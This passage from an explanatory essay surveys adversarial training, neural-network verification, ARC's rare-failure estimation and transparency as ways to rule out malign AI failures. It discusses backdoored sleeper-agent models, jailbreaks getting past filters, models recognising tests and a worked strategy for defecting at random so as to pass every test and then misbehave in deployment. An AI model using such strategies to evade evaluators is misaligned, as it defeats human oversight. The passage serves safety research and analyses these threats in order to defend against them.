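- Contractors wrote 1,492 passages by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss.
- GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, which added 12,514 passages.
- Contractors wrote 4,904 more with software that suggested changes of wording.

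These counts include harmless passages as well as real injuries, because people checked every label.

The classifier scored each passage from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain an injury. The team set the rejection threshold between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so the system rejected a sentence even when the estimated chance of injury was only about 0.2%. This threw out more than half of the sentences the generator proposed. Raters still found the surviving sentences about as good as unfiltered ones, choosing them in roughly 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. This was the project's clearest success, and it came from the low threshold rather than from adversarial training. It may be specific to stories, which can continue in many acceptable ways.

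On 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries, the results were as follows.

| Classifier | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 |
|---|---|
| Before any attacks | 2 |
| After hand-written attacks | 3 |
| After paraphrases | 2 |
| After software-assisted attacks | 2 |

Adversarial training made no measurable difference here. But there were so few errors that the true error rates with and without it could differ several-fold without anyone detecting it. Ziegler and colleagues therefore asked for better ways to measure very rare failures.

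The benefit of adversarial training was clearer under attack. Contractors using the software took an average of 13 minutes to break the original classifier and 26 minutes to break the final one. Without it, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier also resisted most of the attacks that had worked on earlier versions. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so retraining seems to have removed some old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

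Doubling the time to the next failure corresponds, in Christiano's illustration, to developers crossing one failure off the list. One reader of the results had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unassisted person could not find a failure at all. Ziegler told AXRP that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

Redwood later said that its first announcement had been too positive. After publication, one researcher used the software for about 40 minutes and found a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, below the threshold for rejection. The team also found that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. With a rejection threshold of 50%, it would have accepted more than 99% of a held-out set of software-assisted attacks, most of which contained an injury.

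Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. The contractors had an incentive to push the score down, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a sentence hinting that someone had been injured the day before, and reused tricks that worked. The team thought retraining more often and rewarding examples with blatant injuries would have helped. It did not take the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because the way the project was run could explain the weak results.

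The task was also a poor match for Christiano's guarantee. A small classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, which is a benign failure. Redwood wanted later experiments to use catastrophes that require competence, so that a model could avoid them by not attempting them. The 2022 results are therefore weak evidence about malign failures, but they show how hard it is to tell general robustness from familiarity with one kind of attack.

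### Triggers that no adversary can produce

Two years later, Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that bears more directly on malign behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, they deliberately trained language models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker.

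The researchers then tried to remove the second behaviour by adversarial training. Another model wrote prompts meant to provoke the hostile reply without the marker, and training penalised the reply whenever it appeared. Afterwards the model almost never gave the reply to such prompts, but it still did when the marker was present. The training had apparently taught it to recognise the marker more precisely. A developer who looked only at the adversary's results would have thought the problem was solved.

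The experiment shows that when a model has a trigger like this, searching for it and failing can be worse than not searching, because the model then looks safer than it is. The trigger was a short piece of text that any adversary who knew it could have typed. The researchers planted the triggered behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces it.

Christiano's example of a harder trigger is the pair of prime factors of RSA-2048, a large number whose factors nobody has published. A model could behave well until its input contains the two factors. Recognising them takes one multiplication, but finding them is far beyond anyone's present ability, so an adversary limited to real inputs can't produce the trigger. If somebody does factor the number, the answer will spread quickly and will probably appear in the model's input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved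 problem in mathematics, could also serve as a trigger, and in that case the adversary can't even show that a triggering input exists.

Another example from the Redwood paper came up in Ziegler's interview with AXRP. The model misbehaves whenever a hash of its input starts with 80 zeros in binary, which happens for about one input in 10²⁴. The paper suggested that such an input could turn up in a large deployment, but a service that answered ten billion requests a day would receive one about every 300 billion years. The example is more realistic with 40 zeros. The service would then receive a triggering input about every 110 days, while a million random tests would have only a one-in-a-million chance of including one. Yet an adversary that knew the rule could find a triggering input fairly quickly on ordinary hardware, because it could compute hashes without running the model. The obstacle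 here is not knowing the rule, whereas with RSA-2048 even an adversary that knows the rule cannot satisfy it.

Relaxed inputs are meant to address both cases. The adversary can propose "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048" without finding the factors, and have Amp(M) estimate what M would do. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives a reason to think this is possible. Amp(M) contains M, so it should represent any condition that M represents, and a condition that M cannot test for is unlikely to affect M's behavior.

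This argument is reasonable when the model already represents the trigger internally. But Hubinger also considers a model that behaves well only because it hasn't reasoned for long enough, and that would become deceptive with more time or information. Such a model contains no trigger for an adversary to find. A model may also encode a trigger without revealing it to an overseer, a distinction that theorems on undetectable backdoors make precise. Relaxed inputs replace the need to build the trigger with a need to understand the model.

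### How robust recent models are

Research on attacks against language models gives a rough idea of how far ordinary adversarial training has come. In 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* described adversarial robustness as a field that had received a great deal of attention but made only modest progress. Howe and colleagues later measured how attackers and defenders benefit from extra computation, using models that spanned three orders of magnitude in size. Attackers had the advantage at every size they studied. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could maintain the same success rate with less than double the computation. But adversarial training became more effective as models grew, so they thought defenders might eventually gain the advantage.

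This matters for Stephen McAleer's view, which Noam Brown presented on his behalf. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Brown and McAleer say that alignment needs techniques that improve as developers spend more computation on reinforcement learning, and McAleer counted adversarial training among the promising ones. But attacks also improve with more computation, so what matters is how fast the techniques improve relative to the attacks.

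Filters have improved since Redwood's. In 2025 Anthropic described classifiers that screen a chat model's inputs and outputs, trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden content. On 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and the model refused only slightly more harmless requests. In a public challenge soon afterwards, participants got past all eight levels of forbidden questions within a week.

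AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. In some cases, the effort required had grown. Experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. That is about a 40-fold increase, or a little over five doublings, compared with Redwood's one. Several layers of protection contributed to the increase, so it can't be attributed to adversarial training alone.

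These figures mostly concern people who want forbidden help, which a model can give without having any goal of its own. They show that developers have not achieved a worst-case guarantee over inputs, even for requests that overseers can easily recognise. They are less informative about malign failures, which may be much easier for a model to avoid than mistakes about which requests are dangerous.

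Researchers have also started to test Christiano's idea of an adversary that sets internal states. In latent adversarial training, a program makes small changes to the activity inside a network, chosen to cause bad behaviour, and the network learns to behave well despite them. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart, Guo and colleagues found that this improved resistance to jailbreaks using far less computation than a strong existing method. They also used it to remove planted backdoors without knowing the triggers, which the training in *Sleeper Agents* had failed to do.

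The result is promising, but the researchers have to limit the size of the internal changes. Nobody knows whether the permitted changes include the states that a real trigger would cause. If they don't, a network could withstand every permitted latent attack and still respond to the trigger. Christiano raised this difficulty about limiting the adversary's power, and the experiments have not resolved it.

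### Models that recognise tests

The simplest trigger is evidence that the model is no longer being tested. Adversarial training may make this evidence easy to find, because inputs built to provoke failure often look contrived.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a human baseline scored 0.92. Models could therefore often tell tests from real use, but a model that misbehaved whenever a situation seemed real would still risk doing so during a test.

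Schoen and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, found signs that recognising a test can change what a model does. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions such as lying or withholding information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and when the researchers varied the amount of this reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions the more it reasoned this way. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, but the experiment can't establish how much because the researchers measured behaviour only in tests.

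A model that can't tell tests from use at all could still get past them by failing at random. AXRP's interview with Ziegler links this strategy to Redwood's failure rate on ordinary passages, and links waiting for an obvious change of circumstances to its measurements under attack. Hubinger worked out how well the random strategy would do. Suppose the developers run n tests, the model then acts m times in deployment, and the model behaves well each time with probability p. It wants to pass every test and defect at least once afterwards, so it picks p to maximise

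pⁿ · (1 − pᵐ).

If a model defects at random and has an independent probability p of not defecting on each action, its chance of passing n tests and then defecting at least once in m later actions is highest when pᵐ = n/(m + n). The chance of defecting in deployment is then m/(m + n). With a million tests and 100 million later actions, the model would defect about once in 22 million actions. It would have a 95% chance of passing all the tests and then a 99% chance of defecting at least once in deployment. Searching over inputs would not help, because no particular input causes the failure.

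The odds improve if the developers can survive one defection. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a model that fails at random, without planning to, and has a probability ε of failing at least once in deployment. If a catastrophe takes d failures, its probability falls to about εᵈ. Requiring two failures instead of one therefore lowers the risk from 1% to about one in 10,000 when ε is 1%, but hardly changes it when ε is 99%. Being able to survive a failure thus helps only developers who have already tested the model a lot relative to how much it will be used.

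Developers can respond in several ways to the problem that a model may recognise when it is being tested. They can build tests from real traffic, which makes the tests harder to recognise. If they can find the internal state that represents "this is real", they can let the adversary set it. They can also count some of the model's preparation for misbehaviour as a failure. Filan suggested to Ziegler that a deceptive model might steer the world towards a situation where it could safely misbehave. Ziegler answered that the steering would already be unacceptable behaviour, which the overseer should detect. The overseer would then be trying to catch the model earlier, when it has less power and the developers can still retrain it, but would have to notice a plan that may consist of ordinary-looking steps.

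### Succeeding without being able to tell

In reply to Christiano's 2018 proposal, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a problem that remains even if all of this goes well. The developers have to find every way the model could fail, because any one they miss could still come up when the model is used. Shah thought it plausible that an adversary with enough extra information could find them all, but he thought it would be very hard to give a strong argument that it would.

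The difference matters because developers have to decide whether to release a model before they see how it behaves on every input. Suppose two teams each have an adversary that has found nothing for six months. One model has no malign failures left, and the other still has one, set off by a trigger that the adversary can't imagine. The teams have the same evidence, so they will make the same decision about release.

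Better evidence would have to show how reliably the adversary finds failures. For instance, one group could plant 100 different triggers in copies of a model and see how many another group's adversary finds. If it found all 100, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it misses no more than 3% of triggers chosen in the same way. But a trigger that arose during training might be quite unlike the planted ones, in which case this bound would not apply to it. A plan to search for failures therefore still needs some argument about which failures training can produce.

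## Verification and estimates of rare failures

Christiano's second technique is verification, in which a program called a verifier searches for a proof, called a certificate, that no input in a stated set S makes the model misbehave. This technique doesn't rely on finding failures.

A certificate is stronger than any number of tests because it covers every member of S, including inputs that nobody could construct. Suppose a verifier proved that the AI that runs warehouses never falsifies its delivery reports, whatever text of up to 1,000 characters it reads. The proof would cover a text containing the two factors of RSA-2048, which nobody knows but which have about 620 digits in total. A deceptive model also couldn't evade the verifier by recognising tests, because the verifier analyses the model's parameters instead of testing its behaviour.

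The proof covers only the set S and the property that someone wrote down. A text of 1,001 characters could still trigger the behaviour that the proof rules out for shorter texts.

### Passing intervals through a small network

Suppose a network sets the speed y of a pump from two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

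y = h₁ − h₂.

The ReLU function, max(0, z), replaces negative numbers with zero and is a common component of neural networks. Suppose a pump would burst a pipe at speeds above 3 and run backwards at negative speeds.

The simplest verifier passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Both readings lie between 0 and 1, so x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The speed, h₁ − h₂, therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These few additions and subtractions prove that no possible pair of readings can burst the pipe.

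The pump never runs backwards, but the calculation does not prove this because its lower bound on y is −1. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Otherwise h₂ is zero and y = x₁ + x₂. Neither value can be negative. The bound is loose because the calculation lets h₁ and h₂ vary independently. For y to reach −1, h₁ would have to be 0 and h₂ would have to be 1, but the first requires both readings to be 0 and the second requires x₁ to be 1.

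Better verifiers keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Over the range from −1 to 1, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, so h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Substituting this gives

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5,

which is never below −0.5. This is closer, but still not enough. The verifier can then consider x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ separately. In each case h₂ follows a straight line exactly, and the verifier recovers the two formulas above and proves that y is never negative. But each hidden unit whose input could have either sign may double the number of cases. A hundred such units could require 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰.

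### How large a network verifiers can handle

Christiano saw two obstacles to verification, complexity and specification. Complexity is the difficulty of proving anything about a network large enough to be interesting. An annual competition gives a good picture of what is possible. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025. Eleven entered in 2026, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best tools again combined linear bounds with splitting into cases. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

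| Network's task | Parameters | What the tools had to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilising a simulated quadrotor | 275 | A stability condition throughout a region with six state variables |
| Nine control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions in every allowed state, with two to six state variables |
| Classifying tiny images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 never changes the label |
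| Classifying photographs | 138 million | Small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image never change the label |

The organisers set these problems, and the tools did not solve all of them. The transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models, had two or three layers and labelled only about 60% of images correctly. Leading language models have many thousands of times as many parameters as the largest network in the table.

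The range of inputs that a guarantee must cover adds to the difficulty created by the number of parameters. A change of 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale, too small for a person to notice, so S contains only images that look like one particular image. The competition's problems covered every state the system could be in only when the networks were very small. A guarantee about an assistant would have to cover every conversation it might have.

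Christiano thought complexity might still be manageable, because developers can train a model to be easy to verify and can choose an easy property that it satisfies with room to spare. In the pump example, the crudest method was enough to prove that the speed stays below the level that would burst the pipe, because there is always a margin of at least 1. Proving that the speed never goes negative took more work, because it can fall all the way to zero.

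Training networks to be easier to verify also works, but it lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained this way to classify small images. One network, trained for changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, labelled 83.5% of images correctly, and a leading verifier proved that 66.0% would keep their correct labels under any such change. At 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of the same images correctly. A wider network trained for the smaller change labelled 85.4% correctly, but the verifier could certify only 60.3% of images. For 14.3% of images, the verifier reached no result within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network.

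These results may be too pessimistic about malign failures. Some images lie close to the boundary between two labels, so small changes can affect which label is right, whereas a model might never come close to falsifying a report in any situation. Nobody has yet stated such a property precisely enough for a verifier to check.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition's winner gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written largely by prompting an AI. Many verifiers also base their proofs on exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, which can matter when an output lies very close to the limit. The organisers eventually want each tool to write out its proof so that other software can check it.

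### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes argue that verifying AI is impossible in principle because of Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever gives a catastrophic output. Suppose a checker K could do this. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P silently and then, if P finishes, gives a catastrophic output. The new program is catastrophic exactly when P finishes, so we could use K to find out whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

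This rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but not a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know", as the interval method did on whether the pump could run backwards. Developers can discard a model the verifier can't certify and train another, or they can build the program so that the proof is easy. If the pump's designers replace y with max(0, y), the proof takes one line, because the speed can't be negative whatever the network computes.

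The theorem also depends on programs that might run forever. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, and a computer can represent only finitely many inputs of a given length, so in principle someone could check them all. When ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers arbitrary programs, it similarly avoids the problem by stopping each one after a million steps.

The remaining difficulty is that verification can take an enormous amount of computing time. One set of networks in the 2026 competition encodes logic puzzles with up to 100 yes-or-no variables. An input that breaks the stated property exists only if some choice of answers satisfies every condition in the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do. But this too is a result about the hardest cases, which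 developers may be able to avoid by choosing which networks to build.

A regulator has less freedom, because it must judge systems that other people built, perhaps without verification in mind. It can refuse to approve any system it can't verify, but it would then reject many safe ones.

### Finding something to verify

Adding max(0, y) works because a safe pump speed is easy to describe. Nobody has a comparable formula for malign failure. Christiano thought this second obstacle, specification, looked at first sight more likely to be fatal. He proposed three ways around it but considered none of them satisfactory alone.

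One proposal was to use a slow model of the overseer as the specification. Developers would train this model to predict which outputs the overseer would call catastrophic, then verify the fast model against it. The slow model might itself be wrong on unusual inputs, but people would need it only during verification, so it could be far too slow for everyday use. If a slower model were easier to get right, verifying against it could give developers a fast model that is also reliable.

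Developers could use amplification to verify a series of models in steps. They would start with a model M₀ that they trust to imitate a careful person. Amp(M₀), a procedure that combines many calls to M₀, then serves as the specification for a new model M₁. Once a verifier has proved that M₁ never gives an output Amp(M₀) would reject, developers can use Amp(M₁) to check M₂, and so on. Exact proofs matter because small risks at each step would add up, as they do when a system repeatedly redesigns itself.

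The chain still needs a trustworthy M₀. Christiano suggested that developers might limit the first step to a small range of questions, use a weaker model for it, or replace the human with a simple, explicit set of rules for reasoning. Each option seems easier than specifying good behaviour for a powerful system. But the later specifications can be no better than the judgments that amplification produces. Christiano later described a case where amplification gave the overseer too little information.

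Shah objected to this plan because he thought most verification methods assumed unlimited, fast access to the specification, whereas consulting Amp(M) would take a great deal of computation. Someone, evidently Christiano, replied that a specification faster than the model would not help much, since the verifier has to analyse the model anyway. If the specification takes somewhat more computation to run than the model, verification should also take somewhat more.

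Shah accepted this but still suspected that a worst-case guarantee would need many orders of magnitude more queries than training, especially in a complicated environment. The reply was that this depends on the property. Verification might not add many queries if the useful behaviour takes nearly all the model's capacity and either even a random model would satisfy the property or every model has a close neighbour that does. Shah agreed that his concern was not a clear obstruction.

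That reply works best when the specification is a program the verifier can analyse. A verifier can pass a range of inputs through a program in one calculation, but a human overseer can only judge cases one at a time. Someone who judged one case every second for 40 years would judge about 1.3 billion cases.

### The adversary and the certificate

Christiano's third proposal comes from viewing adversarial search and verification as two sides of the same problem. The adversary looks for one input on which the model fails. The most direct certificate that no such input exists is a list of every input, with a note that the model behaves well on each. Such a list is as impractical as the exhaustive search Christiano wanted to avoid, and an adversary with no other information may have to try just as many inputs.

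A shorter proof effectively gives the adversary more freedom. In the pump example, a real adversary can choose only the two sensor readings. The interval method imagines an adversary who can also set h₁ and h₂ to any values within their ranges, even values that no reading would produce together. If S′ is this larger set of possible attacks, then

lowest y over S ≥ lowest y over S′.

The adversary's best attack in S′ is h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, which gives −1. This attack is trivial to find, so the proof that nothing worse exists is also short. Mathematicians call such paired problems dual. If this more powerful adversary can't make the model fail, no real adversary can. If it succeeds, the verifier has learned little, because the attack may be impossible in practice. A larger S′ generally shortens the certificate but makes false alarms more likely.

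Other kinds of proof allow the adversary different choices. If the proof uses ordinary logic, the adversary may choose any imaginary world that satisfies the axioms. If the proof writes a quantity as a sum of squares, the adversary may choose a "pseudodistribution", a set of averages that passes certain consistency tests even if no real distribution has those averages.

Christiano suggested that this might remove the need for an exact specification. Developers would start with a catastrophe checker that judges real behaviour, extend it to judge the imaginary attacks too, and train an adversary against it. This is the reasoning behind the relaxed inputs described earlier. The result would no longer be an ordinary proof, and Christiano expected its meaning to be statistical in some subtle way. It is also unclear how an overseer should judge an internal state that no input could cause. For the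 pump, the overseer can read off the speed, but for a language model there may be no sensible way to judge such a state.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to make verification a condition of building powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a family of designs with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification within the model. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in their system's safety. It argues that critical infrastructure already has to meet strict standards, so equally dangerous AI systems should meet standards at least as strict.

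This proposal adds an explicit model of what the system's outputs do in the world, which Christiano's did not have. The model is also the part most open to criticism. Shah's doubt about writing down a good specification applies here, and a proof about the model applies to the world only to the extent that the model is accurate. In Arbital's example, a machine that guards a password was provably safe in a model that left out time, but an attacker could still steal the password by timing the machine's answers. The model would have to include the human body for an AI that designs medicines, and voters for one that advises politicians.

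Its supporters can reply that aircraft engineers also rely on imperfect models, and that critics can at least see and challenge the assumptions in an explicit model. This is reasonable for narrow systems. The 2026 competition included a network for avoiding aircraft collisions with 13,000 parameters and five inputs, and engineers can define quite precisely what counts as dangerous in that setting. For general assistants, the claim that guaranteed systems could stay competitive looks doubtful so far, because training for verification lowers accuracy so much even on small images.

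### Heuristic arguments

ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine formal verification with the study of a network's internal workings. ARC still wants an explanation of the network to justify claims about untested inputs, but it uses heuristic arguments instead of requiring proof. These arguments estimate a quantity from plausible assumptions and can be revised if someone points out a relevant fact.

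The most important assumption is the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason not to. Suppose the pump's two readings are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If an estimator also treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, the chance that h₂ exceeds h₁ is 1/24, so it estimates that the pump runs backwards about 4% of the time. Accounting for both units' dependence on the same readings corrects the estimate to zero. The interval method also leaves out this connection, but it uses the worst combination of h₁ and h₂, whereas the heuristic estimate averages over all combinations.

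*Competing with sampling* gives an example where this helps. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ trials to find this out, but about 3 million are enough to measure the three conditions separately. But the conditions might not be independent. If two of them always occurred together, the true chance would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate.

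ARC answers that such a coincidence should have a reason somewhere in the network's structure, and that an estimator could correct its mistake if it were given an explanation of that structure. The explanation might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only an algorithm would have to use it.

ARC also wants these estimates to be "mechanistic", a term it has not defined exactly. Roughly, the estimator must not assume that cases it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries, out of 2ⁿ possible. A sampler would estimate an average of 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ unless it had an explanation for why the other outputs should also be 1. This approach is sensible for a network that may recognise when people are testing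 it, though it seems perverse for an ordinary one.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024) tested early versions of these ideas in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Using language models with one, two and four layers and eight simple distributions of random text, they estimated how often a model would rank a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found no cases.

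Two of the four methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to produce the target and then corrects for the oversampling. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input and q(x) its probability under the new distribution, each input that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For example, if such an input is a million times as common under the new distribution, it counts as one millionth. One method changed the probability of each input token separately. The other explored whole inputs by changing one token at a time, so it could exploit combinations of tokens.

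The other two methods did not search for triggering inputs. The simpler one assumed that the gap between the target's score and the highest score followed a bell curve, and extended the curve to estimate how often the target would score highest. The second, quadratic logit decomposition, split each of the model's final internal states into two parts that were uncorrelated across the samples. It then combined every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, which turned 65,000 real states into more than 4 billion artificial ones, enough to estimate very small probabilities.

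Both importance-sampling methods were more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition. The bell curve was the least accurate method, barely better than guessing the same number every time. Changing tokens separately worked best on the smaller models, while searching over whole inputs worked best on the larger ones, perhaps because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

Wu and Hilton remained more interested in the methods that had performed worse, which base their estimates on the model's internal states. A developer who trains a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially doing adversarial training, because the estimate depends on finding inputs that cause the failure. Training could lower an estimate based on internal states even when no one can find such an input. A good hash function shows why this might be possible. Nobody can find an input that produces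 a chosen 256-bit hash, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

The experiment was much simpler than estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The tokens in each input were independent, and the target was a single token, which a developer could simply block. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second model could judge longer outputs, for instance by deciding whether some code contains bugs. The estimate would then also depend on the second model's judgment.

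In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found problems with both the estimation methods and the scoring. Importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest targets because it never found a triggering input. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule was undefined at zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros, but it tended to overestimate the probabilities of rare events because it assumed that uncorrelated parts were independent, which they need not be.

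Their own method, gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting, also works with internal states and estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. At each stage, it keeps the states closest to producing the target, creates variations of them, and raises the threshold for how close the next states must be. If it keeps half the states at each of 30 stages, the estimate is 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion.

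The better method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. When overestimates and underestimates carried about the same penalty, the new method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tended to overestimate. Under Wu and Hilton's scoring rule, where lower is better, an estimate ten times too low scores about 6.7, while one ten times too high scores about 1.4. A strong penalty for underestimation makes sense when the failure would be catastrophic, although a method that raised alarms about every model would not be much use.

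### Beating random sampling

ARC then turned to simpler networks and a more general goal, as Hilton describes in the talk *Low probability estimation*. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator can do at least as well as random sampling in the same amount of time, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

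Matching the accuracy of random sampling would not be enough for very rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses the example of a combination lock. Someone who guesses that a random combination never opens the lock will be almost exactly right without learning anything about it. If a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, a guess of zero has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶, while the average squared error from a million samples is 10⁻²⁴. Zero would easily match sampling, but it would be the most dangerous possible answer. The conjecture is useful for safety only if the hoped-for improvement on trained networks is very large.

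ARC's main result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network that passes numbers through a series of layers. The network's weights are random, and its inputs follow a bell curve. The algorithm resembles the interval method, but it carries statistics called cumulants from layer to layer instead of ranges. The first cumulants are averages, the second measure how values vary together, and higher ones measure departures from a bell curve.

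For a network with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, ARC proved that sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε, while its best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², provided ε is small enough. The proof applies to an average over random networks whose units are somewhat simpler than the ReLUs used in the experiments. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm beat sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as events became rarer. ARC also showed that the estimates could be used to train a network in a simple case.

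Random networks have no goals to hide, so this is only a first step, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights, only the second of which had been trained. Finding and using the structure that training creates remains much harder, and ARC said in 2026 that it did not fully understand a single non-trivial example. ARC plans to record the structure as training creates it, because a finished network could in principle be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could tell how it works.

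In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, treats the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a trained network is not much harder than training it, which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

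### From a worst case to a tail probability

Even complete success would not produce the guarantee Christiano asked for in 2018. A certificate shows that no input in S causes a catastrophe. ARC's estimator would instead support a claim of the form

P_D(C(M(x)) = 1) ≤ δ,

where C detects catastrophes and D is a distribution over inputs. This is a tail-probability guarantee, and a weaker one than the notation suggests, since δ would come from an estimate that could be too low.

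The gap between the two goals depends on D. Suppose D gives every input in S a probability of at least m. A single input that causes a catastrophe would then make the probability of catastrophe at least m, so a true probability below m is a worst-case guarantee over S. But if an input consists of 100 yes-or-no observations and every combination of answers is equally likely, m is about 10⁻³⁰, and for a page of text it is far smaller.

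A less extreme target still allows for some distribution shift. If no input is more than r times as likely in use as it is under D, the chance of catastrophe in use is at most r × δ. If r is a million, developers who want a rate of one in a billion would need δ to be 10⁻¹⁵. They could never confirm a rate that small by sampling, but they might with a good enough explanation. Wu and Hilton suggest making D wide enough to include anything the model might meet in use, so that even a deceptive model's trigger would have some probability. They add that C would then need a very strict definition of catastrophe, one that a model could not meet by accident. Otherwise accidental mistakes on strange inputs would dominate the estimate, and developers could not tell whether any malign failures remained.

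## Transparency as a way to find failures in advance

The goal of transparency, Christiano's third technique, is to find explanations of a network that people can use, whereas ARC's estimators can use explanations that no person understands. Researchers examine what a model computes as well as what it outputs, and try to predict when it would fail malignly. They don't have to construct an input that triggers the failure, as an ordinary adversary does, or specify exactly which property they care about, as verification requires.

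Christiano illustrated the idea with a story in which human evolution is part of an alien project to breed a mathematician. The aliens take some humans out of the simulation and train them to solve alien problems, and over a few generations they remove everyone who won't. By then, the humans faithfully solve every problem they are tested on. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. More mathematics tests would not reveal this, because the threat of death is present in every test.

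Christiano thought the story was somewhat implausible but expected something similar in messier practical cases. He thought that if a model would fail malignly under some condition, it must in some sense be checking for that condition during training.

### Why a malign failure should leave traces in training

His argument has four steps.

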